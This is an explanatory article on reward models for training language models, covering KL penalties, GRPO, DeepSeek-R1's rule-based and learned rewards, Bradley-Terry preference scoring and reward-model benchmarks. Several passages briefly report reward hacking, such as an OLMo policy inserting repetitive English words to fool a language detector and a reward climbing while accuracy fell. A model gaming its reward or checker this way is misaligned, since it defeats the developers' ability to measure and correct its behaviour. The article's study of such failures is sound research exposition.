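# Learned reward models for writing and dialogue, and their over-optimisation when combined with rule-based rewards

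## How rewards train a language model, and which tasks a rule can score

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect the answer's quality. Chatbot developers use these numbers in reinforcement learning, a late phase of training in which a language model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm makes the better-rated kinds of answer more common. An ordinary computer program can score a sum or a piece of code, and its score is called a rule-based reward. No such program exists for essays or conversations, so developers train a reward model on comparisons between answers. Its score is only a proxy for what people want, and if a language model is trained against it for long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

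Some systems train on both kinds of reward. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained with rules that score mathematics and code and learned reward models that score writing and role-play. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the method in unusual detail.

### The training loop

In pretraining, a language model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each one from those before it. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given, so it does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human preferences, gives the example of a pretrained model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model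 to reproduce those answers token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly ten thousand such examples. Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million.

Training by imitation gives equal weight to everything in the data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) expresses this weight as a coefficient that multiplies each training update, where an update makes a given piece of text more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token. Another method samples several answers from the model and fine-tunes on only the correct ones, so the coefficient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient depends on the answer's score. It can be large or small, and a negative coefficient makes the answer less probable.

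The language model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. Given a prompt, the policy samples several answers, and a scorer gives each one a single number as its reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward answers more probable, and the next round starts with new answers from the adjusted policy. Training this way doesn't require example answers for the policy to copy. The reward usually comes only at the end of an answer, so a solution of thirty thousand tokens may receive just one number.

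Most versions of the loop add a brake:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning began. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference's, and is zero when the two are identical. It is the log of an answer's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the reference, averaged over answers the policy writes. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows how practitioners estimate it by sampling answers from the policy, computing the log probabilities of the same tokens under both models, and subtracting.

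The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given amount of drift from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, which the reference model finds equally likely, and A gets a reward of 1 while B gets 0. Lambert shows that the best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.5, A has a probability of 88% and B 12%, at a KL divergence of about 0.33. With β at 0.1, the policy produces B about once in 22,000 answers.

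The less a run's designers trust the score, the stronger the penalty they need for moving away from the reference model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models in its report, with a weak penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Lambert reports that by 2026 several large recipes had dropped the penalty altogether, including those for the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He connects the penalty's smaller role with the view that rule-based rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

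A scorer can also improve answers without changing the model's weights. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score, so every use takes more computation. As n grows, the choice depends more on the score, including its flaws. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, a simple training method known as rejection sampling.

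### GRPO and the advantage

A reward of 1 means little until one knows what the policy usually earns on that prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, gets its yardstick from the other answers to the same prompt. It samples a group of G answers, scores them all, and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If a model gives four answers to an arithmetic question and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The same reward of 1 therefore carries three times as much weight in training when only one of the four answers is right.

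Under this formula, multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. If all four answers score the same, whether all right or all wrong, every numerator is zero and the group gives no training signal.

GRPO turns advantages into an update by multiplying each one by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old probability. It clips that ratio so that no single batch moves the policy too far. PPO, an older algorithm, compares rewards against the predictions of a separate value model, which is usually about as large as the policy and predicts the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek says it left out the value model because it uses a lot of memory and because predicting from a partial answer works badly when the later part of a long solution may contradict the earlier part.

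### The rules behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained on rule-based rewards alone. Its reward was a sum of two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward scores the final result. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its answer in a marked place, such as a box. A program then compares it with a stored reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, a compiler and a suite of tests check the submitted code. The format reward gives the model credit for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags, regardless of the reasoning's quality. If each reward is worth one point, a right answer with tagged reasoning earns 2, while a wrong answer with tagged reasoning earns 1, the same as a right answer without the tags.

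Training with these two rules raised the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run lasted 10,400 steps, with 512 answers scored in each step, or about 5.3 million in total.

A fixed program suits a run of that length because it computes the same function at the last step as at the first. A learned reward model may become less reliable during the run. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the model learns from a finite set of answers and has to extrapolate as the policy's answers grow less like them. DeepSeek declined to use neural reward models on reasoning tasks for a similar reason. It had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy finds ways to score well without doing what the designers intended. It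 also noted that retraining them during the run takes extra computation and complicates the rest of the training process.

Rules also need no graphics processor memory, but running code to check an answer takes time. DeepSeek had to schedule its checks in parallel with other work to hide the delay, and it says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the checks were slow.

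A rule gives training a fixed target, but whether that target is the right one depends on the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits verifiable rewards with "the absence of reward model error" and lists a single failure mode, solutions that pass the check without being correct. That is a large exception. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on a small budget with programs that score the output, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

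### What makes a task verifiable

A task is verifiable if a fixed program can check whether an answer succeeds, reliably enough that training on the results produces more real successes. The program may use material that developers stored with the prompt, such as a reference answer or a set of tests. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares this material to a certificate in complexity theory, because it lets a program check an answer that the program could never have found.

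A program that scores a task can run as intended and still misjudge success, so its verdicts need to be checked against a standard outside the program. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes the training of models that operate a computer through its screen. Every training task there must have a checker that returns 0 in the starting state and 1 in a reference state where the job is done. A checker that meets this condition may still recognise only the reference solution, so a later stage tests whether it captures the instruction. DeepSeek did something comparable for 7,655 competition programming problems whose official tests were not public. A language model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. DeepSeek discarded the tests that known correct submissions failed, then selected tests that caught known incorrect ones.

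A checker's reliability depends on two kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, it rewards right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time. The policy learns from this gap of 0.85. If the gap were zero, the reward would carry no information about whether an answer is right.

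Answer matching usually errs by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) ran a rule-based checker over a model's answers to 500 mathematics problems and counted 52 false negatives and no false positives. In one false negative, the reference answer was 448/15625 and the model had written 0.028672, which is the same number. A language model judging the same problems made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. By contrast, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found model-based checkers more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, though easier to hack once a policy was trained against them. It also found that rules miss more correct answers as policies get stronger, so a checker's reliability depends partly on the policy it scores.

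The effect of a checker's errors depends on their pattern as well as their rate. In an extreme test, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a checker that rejected every answer in English, right or wrong, so at the start it rejected nearly all correct answers. Training was slow but did not collapse. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that misled the language detector. If the checker had rejected every answer in some subject, and the policy had no way around it, the policy would have learned nothing in that subject.

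### Three things verifiability is not

Verifiable tasks often have many right answers. For example, endless different programs can sort a list correctly, and all of them will pass the tests. A task with a single right answer may still be unverifiable. A specific number of people stood in Trafalgar Square at noon on 1 May 1900, but no program can check a guess at it. Other tasks fall in between, such as naming a Dutch soccer player, an example from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A stored list of famous players would include most good answers, but a correct, obscure name would still take some work to confirm.

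A task is objective if its answers are right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, but a program can't always check them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* notes that a prompt may fully determine an answer that is intractable to compute, although the paper still calls such tasks "fully verifiable". A program can also score some tasks that depend on taste. For example, if a reader's choice between two poems is on record, a program can easily check a prediction of which one the reader preferred.

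Whether people agree on an answer is a separate question from whether a program can check it. Nearly everyone would prefer a sincere apology to a sarcastic one, and that agreement is useful for training a reward model, but nobody can write a program that tells the two apart. People disagree about the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, yet a program can mark the answer instantly. Disagreement does limit what a program can check when no amount of further information would resolve it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that no deterministic checker can then be right on every case, because any verdict it returns will contradict some people's legitimate answer.

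### Hard cases

If a user asks for a poem about winter that ends with a given line, a simple program can check the last line but not whether the poem is good. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks of this kind, where failing is evidence that an answer is wrong but passing shows only that the program found none of the faults it looks for. If the line check is the only reward, an answer consisting of just the required line gets full marks. Once every poem in a GRPO group ends with that line, all the advantages are zero, so training no longer distinguishes good poems from bad ones.

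A rule can compare a translation with a stored reference version, but good translators rarely produce the same sentence, so requiring an exact match would reject almost every good translation. A looser rule can count shared words instead, but its score measures resemblance to one translator's choices, a mistake that the second stage of *UI-Mate* is meant to catch. Rules can check a few parts of a translation, such as whether the numbers are preserved and whether the output is in the right language. DeepSeek used a language rule in training R1, rewarding the share of words in the model's reasoning that belonged to the target language.

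The correctness of a mathematical proof in prose is objective but hard to determine, so DeepSeek left proofs out of its training set of 26,000 mathematics questions. Writing the proof in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid steps, makes the task verifiable, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in prose. When a problem has a numerical answer, a policy can still reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* points out that whether this counts as a false positive depends on whether the designer meant to reward the number or the argument. Whether a problem is verifiable with a given checker therefore also depends on the designer's aim.

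A program can check a summary's length and whether every figure and proper name in it also occurs in the source. Paraphrased claims are harder to check, because deciding whether "sales were disappointing" is a fair account of a table usually takes a model or a person. No rule can judge the choice of what to include. A summary of a drug trial is bad if it leaves out that the trial stopped early because of side effects, even if every sentence in it is true.

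Whether a rule can score a medical answer depends on the form of the question. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, a small part of them on topics such as health and medicine, and a rule scored each answer by whether the model chose the option listed as correct. Advice to a patient who describes chest pain has no such option to match. It has to be accurate, ask for missing information, convey the right degree of urgency and suit the reader. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes verifiable tasks as those an AI can "practice", which requires that attempts can start afresh, that there can be a great many of them, and that something can reward them. A patient's recovery fails at least the first two of these conditions, so it would not make a usable reward either.

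Ordinary requests often mix criteria that a rule can check with criteria that it can't. For example, someone might ask for a letter to a landlord, in German and under 200 words, that states the rent as €940 and asks firmly but politely for a repair. Short programs could check the language, the length, the rent figure and the presence of a greeting, but not whether the letter is firm, polite or likely to get the repair done. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, observes that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, even where verification is possible, and so treats them as a complement to learned rewards. Another language model can score the remaining criteria using a rubric, which is a list of criteria, but that score is also a learned reward. DeepSeek used no accuracy rule for its roughly 66,000 general prompts, which covered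 creative writing, editing, factual questions and role-play. Rules scored only the format of the responses and the share of the reasoning that was in the target language, and learned reward models scored the rest.

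## Preference reward models: why writing and dialogue need them, and what their scores mean

DeepSeek scored writing and role-play with a preference reward model. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have a person or another model pick the better answer in each pair, and train a network to give that answer the higher score. The argument for going to this trouble has four premises:

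1. No program can decide whether an essay or a conversation is good.
2. People compare two answers more reliably than they grade one.
3. People cannot label every answer that a training run produces.
4. A model fitted to a sample of comparisons predicts people's choices well enough on new answers.

The method predates modern chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the tasks' reward functions. Non-experts compared pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour, and the agents trained on a reward learned from those choices. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviours.

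OpenAI researchers then moved the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it from summarization to almost anything a customer might type. That project produced InstructGPT, and about 40 contractors supplied the judgments.

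### Programs and imitation as alternatives

Summarisation is a good test of the claim that no program can decide quality, because researchers already had a program, ROUGE, that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model predicted people's choices between summaries better than ROUGE did, and that people preferred summaries optimised against the reward model to those optimised against ROUGE.

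This result doesn't rule out a better program, and a program can be useful without capturing everything about quality. If most of what people ask for were easy to check, developers could accept a poor score on the rest. But most of the requests in InstructGPT's data weren't easy to check. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors sort customers' prompts by type, and about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming, while only about 18% were classification or question answering. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks that lean towards tasks a program can score. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The premise therefore holds in a modest form, which is that people ask for a lot of writing and nobody has a program that judges it as well as a learned model does.

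A developer could also do without a score and stop at supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's report, credits this method with precise control over what the model learns, modest computing needs and a low risk of erratic behaviour. A model also can't exploit a fixed set of example answers the way it can exploit a score.

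In both OpenAI projects, however, models trained against a reward model did clearly better than supervised models, which learn by imitation. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written themselves. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained against the reward model 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model about ten times its size 43% of the time. In the InstructGPT project, people preferred the model trained against the reward model to the largest supervised model in 73% of comparisons.

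Stiennon and colleagues suggest several reasons. Imitation treats a made-up fact and a harmless synonym as the same sort of mistake, because both differ from the wording of the example. It also trains the model to reproduce bad examples along with good ones. Comparisons also help because someone who could never write a good sonnet can often tell which of two is better, so a policy trained on comparisons can end up writing better than the people who trained it, and the 61% result is a small example of this.

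The reward-trained models wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters. The rest is still a lot to give up. Few developers have accepted that loss, though it might be reasonable for those who fear over-optimisation more than mediocre prose.

### Comparing and grading

Comparing two essays is plausibly more reliable than grading them, because the reader only has to put them in order. Someone who grades essays out of seven has to apply the same standard to the fiftieth as to the first, and two graders have to mean the same thing by a five. The OpenAI projects are weak evidence that comparisons are more reliable. Stiennon and colleagues cited other researchers' work for their choice of comparisons over grades and did not report a head-to-head test. They still used a seven-point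 scale to find out what had improved.

They did measure how often people agree on comparisons. Their contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% among contractors who had labelled none of it.

Two labellers choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 73% is well above chance but far from consensus. This level of agreement also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose all pairs are equally hard, and each labeller independently picks the more popular answer with probability q. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 72.6% when q is about 84%. Even a perfect reward model, which always picks the more popular answer, would match a given labeller's choice only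 about 84% of the time. If some pairs are harder than others, the limit is lower.

A more serious worry is that people can agree about the wrong thing. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which labellers were happy with summaries that the researchers considered poor. To avoid this, they coached their own labellers with detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Some of the 77% agreement therefore reflects labellers learning what the researchers wanted. Coaching can't explain all of it, since the researchers agreed with one another no more often. But agreement between labellers doesn't show that users would agree with them. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers had not written the prompts and could only guess what the customer wanted.

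Comparisons also omit how good each answer is on its own. If both answers to a medical question are dangerous, the labeller still picks one, and the reward model learns to score that one higher.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

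P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Each extra point multiplies the higher-scoring answer's odds of winning by about 2.7.

In a reward model, a neural network supplies the scores. Ouyang and colleagues started from a language model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, removed the final layer that predicts the next token, and made the network output a single number instead. They then trained it to make this loss small, averaged over all the pairs in their data:

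loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is one minus the probability the network gave to the labeller's choice. This is 0.12 when the network ranks the pair correctly by 2 points and 0.88 when it ranks the pair wrongly by 2 points, so training focuses on the pairs it ranks wrongly.

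Labellers often disagree, and the loss accounts for this. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A to B, widening the gap between the two scores lowers the loss on those 73 judgments and raises it on the other 27. The total loss is smallest at a gap of 1, where the predicted probability is also 73%. In practice few pairs have more than one label, so the network has to estimate from similar pairs how divided people would be.

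Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, so that reading one prompt could yield up to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in the same update solved the problem.

### What a score means

The gap between two answers' scores measures how consistently people would choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If two copies of a job application are identical except that one misspells the employer's name, nearly everyone would choose the clean copy, so the gap should be large even though the two are almost equally good. A strange poem that half of readers love and half can't stand may win half of the votes against a bland one that nobody minds. The right gap is then zero, the same as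 for two poems that nobody can tell apart.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time. Readers' preferences may not follow this pattern, especially if they judge different pairs on different grounds. A single score per answer also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

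The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting all the scores so that their labellers' example answers averaged 0. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the Reddit posters' summaries.

Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so one could shift the scores for each prompt by a different amount without changing the loss, such as by adding 100 to every answer to a tax law question and subtracting 50 from every answer to a request for a limerick. A limerick with a score of 3 therefore isn't necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 2, and neither is necessarily good. GRPO avoids this problem because it compares only answers to the same prompt. The problem arises when a developer sets one pass mark for all prompts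 or keeps the highest-scoring answers across a whole dataset.

### Whether people could label everything

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero involved scoring about 5.3 million answers. If people had judged them at a minute each, a team of 40, the size of InstructGPT's labelling team, would have needed about 2,200 hours per person, which is more than a working year. Training would also have had to pause after every batch until the scores were in. People could in principle label every answer, but the cost and delay make that impractical for runs of this size.

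A better objection is that developers can use comparisons without training a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report results for both methods in *RewardBench 2*. Their starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family, averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks, and DPO raised this to 60.3. They also trained with PPO against reward models they had built from the same kind of preference data. The resulting policies scored about the same as the DPO policy with any decent reward model, and somewhat higher with the best one.

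On those figures, a reward model adds little to what the comparisons already provide, though benchmark tasks are a weaker measure of essay quality than a reader's verdict. The main advantage of a reward model is that it can score answers nobody has compared. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, but a policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers that need scores.

### How well reward models predict people

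Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns only the tastes of the people who labelled its data. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and used them to predict the fifth's. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose other choices had been in the training data. Two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

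That is good evidence for the fourth premise for the kind of answers the labellers had seen, which came mostly from supervised models. Results are weaker on answers from stronger systems. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users chat with two anonymous models at once and vote for the better answer. The best purpose-built reward model they tested matched 66.6% of the votes, leaving out ties. A panel of large language models acting as judges did best overall, with 68.6%. More than six thousand people voted, without coaching, on prompts in over a hundred languages, so much of the shortfall may be disagreement among voters that no model could predict.

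A reward model used to train a policy faces a harder task than either of these tests, because it has to rank several answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and those answers tend to be similar. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy under these conditions. They used an existing high-quality reward model as the gold reward, the measure an experiment treats as the truth, and trained new reward models on its labels. A reward model trained on a standard dataset correctly ranked 76% of answer pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs the policy had written. Training on the policy's own answers raised the second figure to 66%. The gold reward labelled pairs consistently, so human disagreement can't explain the errors.

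### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to training

Training a policy against every candidate reward model would take a lot of compute, so developers usually compare candidates on a benchmark. *RewardBench* (2024) was an early one. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and a reward model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher. As reward models improved, their benchmark scores clustered near the maximum.

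RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench, and *Beyond Rubrics* still used it in June 2026. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users. Usually a prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. One set contains questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score "red" and "green" close together and both well above any wrong answer. All of the leading models did worst on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", even though a few lines of code could check that one perfectly. The best model in the original paper averaged 84.1 overall but scored 66.3 on these instructions.

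Frick and colleagues asked whether such scores predict what happens in training. They took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and had each one rank 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They paired the top answer in each ranking with another answer from the same ranking. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs with DPO, put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

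The untrained model scored 1178 on the Arena's scale, and the best of the nine trained models scored 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of contests against the untrained model. Four of the nine scored slightly lower than the untrained model, by less than the margin of error. One of those four used Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the experiment. The reward models' RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the final Arena scores.

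The nine models were picked for their high scores, so they cover a narrow range, and a negative correlation among them doesn't mean that a bad reward model would have done better. On Frick and colleagues' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, accuracy on the human votes correlated much better with the final results, at 0.77. But they had a dozen measures and a dozen domains to choose from, and with only nine models, some combinations were bound to fit well. Their most useful finding may be that a reward model's score in its worst category predicted the outcome better than its average score did. They suggest that training exploits any domain where the reward model is weak.

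In a larger comparison, Malik and colleagues found that how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness depends on how it is used. When they used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor training results, but reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced equally good policies. Some of the top scorers produced bad ones. These reward models had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, or on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top-ranked reward model's recipe to train one from their own policy's model family, instead of downloading the top-ranked model itself.

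Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but training also depends on the gaps between their scores. Suppose one reward model gives four answers scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives the same answers 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The rankings are identical, so the two models are equally accurate and pick the same answer in best-of-4. But in the simplest kind of policy training, the size of each update depends on how far an answer's reward is from the average, so the second model produces much smaller updates because its scores are nearly equal.

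Razin and colleagues prove that a policy improves slowly when rewards vary little across the answers it is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of those rewards raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several rewards, including the gold reward and a squeezed version that kept all answers in the same order but brought their scores closer together.

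| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

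The squeezed reward ranked every pair of answers correctly, but it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the correlation between variance and improvement was 0.83, while accuracy on its own was negatively correlated with improvement.

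The relationship is negative in large part because of the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but useless. They say the relationship can change with the set of reward models. The effect may also be weaker in GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation spreads the squeezed scores out again. Their main experiments used RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't do this.

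Accuracy still matters, because it determines whether the movement that variance produces in the policy is in the right direction. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most but did not produce the largest gain in gold reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance also depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so the best reward model differed between policies, and no single leaderboard could have ranked the reward models correctly for all of them.

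### How DeepSeek built its helpfulness model

DeepSeek followed the same general recipe for R1's helpfulness model, but made one large change by having its existing chat model, DeepSeek-V3, supply the preferences. The procedure, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, went roughly as follows.

DeepSeek took prompts from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data, leaving out reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3 then judged a pair of candidate answers to each one, using a prompt in the style of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which models judge other models' answers. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the prompt told the judge to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it and correct any mistakes. It then had to consider whether they were helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where the task called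 for it. Finally, it gave one of five verdicts, from "Assistant A is significantly better" through a tie to the same verdict for B.

A language model comparing two answers can favour one because of its position. DeepSeek therefore had each pair judged four times, with the answers in random order each time, and averaged the results. This cancels the bias over the whole dataset but not for every pair. If each order is equally likely and chosen independently, one pair in eight on average gets the same order all four times.

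DeepSeek kept a pair only if the averaged scores of its two answers differed by more than 1. For example, if "significantly better" counts as 2 points, "slightly better" as 1 and a tie as 0, four verdicts of "slightly better" for the same answer would average exactly 1, and DeepSeek would drop the pair. One "significantly better" and three "slightly better" would average 1.25, and DeepSeek would keep it. DeepSeek also made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset, since a reward model can otherwise learn to reward length.

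This left 66,000 pairs, which took at least 264,000 judgments to produce. The reward model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, plus an extra output for the score. DeepSeek trained it for one pass over the data in batches of 256, or about 258 updates. The training examples were at most 8,192 tokens long, but DeepSeek set no such limit when it used the model to score answers. The model scored only the final response, so that rewarding a helpful tone would interfere as little as possible with the policy's reasoning.

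Filtering out close calls removes many wrong labels, but a reward model has to judge close calls in training, when it ranks 16 answers from the same policy. The filter also changes what the scores mean. In a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all comparisons, a score gap of 2 predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. A model fitted only to pairs with a clear winner learns that there is nearly always a clear winner, so its gaps will tend to overstate that probability.

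The source of the labels matters more. No person compared these answers, so the premise that people compare answers reliably doesn't apply. People influenced the labels only indirectly, through the judge's instructions and the human writing that shaped DeepSeek-V3. A gap between two of the helpfulness model's scores therefore estimates how consistently DeepSeek-V3 would prefer one answer to the other. If DeepSeek-V3 rates flattery or tidy bullet points more highly than readers do, averaging four of its judgments won't remove a bias shared by all four, and the filter may even favour pairs in which that bias is strong.

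How much this matters depends on how often such a judge agrees with people. Frick and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek-V3, but they used an Arena-Hard prompt to test other large models against their human votes. GPT-4o matched 67.7% of the votes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, slightly more than the best purpose-built reward model. A strong model judge is therefore a reasonable and far cheaper substitute for an ordinary voter. But the helpfulness model imitates a judge that itself only approximates people's preferences, so errors can enter at both steps.

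### The safety model

DeepSeek trained its safety model on single answers rather than pairs, a method called point-wise. It collected 106,000 prompts with answers written by language models, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines, and trained the model to tell the two apart. Unlike a model trained on pairs, a point-wise model can mark both answers to a prompt as unsafe. Its scores can also have a meaningful zero. In a standard classifier of this type, a score of zero means the answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, whatever the prompt.

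The safety model evaluated the policy's reasoning as well as its final response, because harmful content can appear in either. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the corresponding model scored the answers. An unsafe answer to a helpfulness prompt would therefore lose points only if the helpfulness model happened to give it a low score.

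## Over-optimisation: what it is and how it is measured

A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy it scores keeps changing. Early in training, answers with higher scores also tend to be better. Over-optimisation is the stage at which higher scores no longer mean better answers on average. The proxy reward, which training increases, keeps rising while the gold reward, which is treated as the true measure, falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this as a common outcome of training against a fixed reward model.

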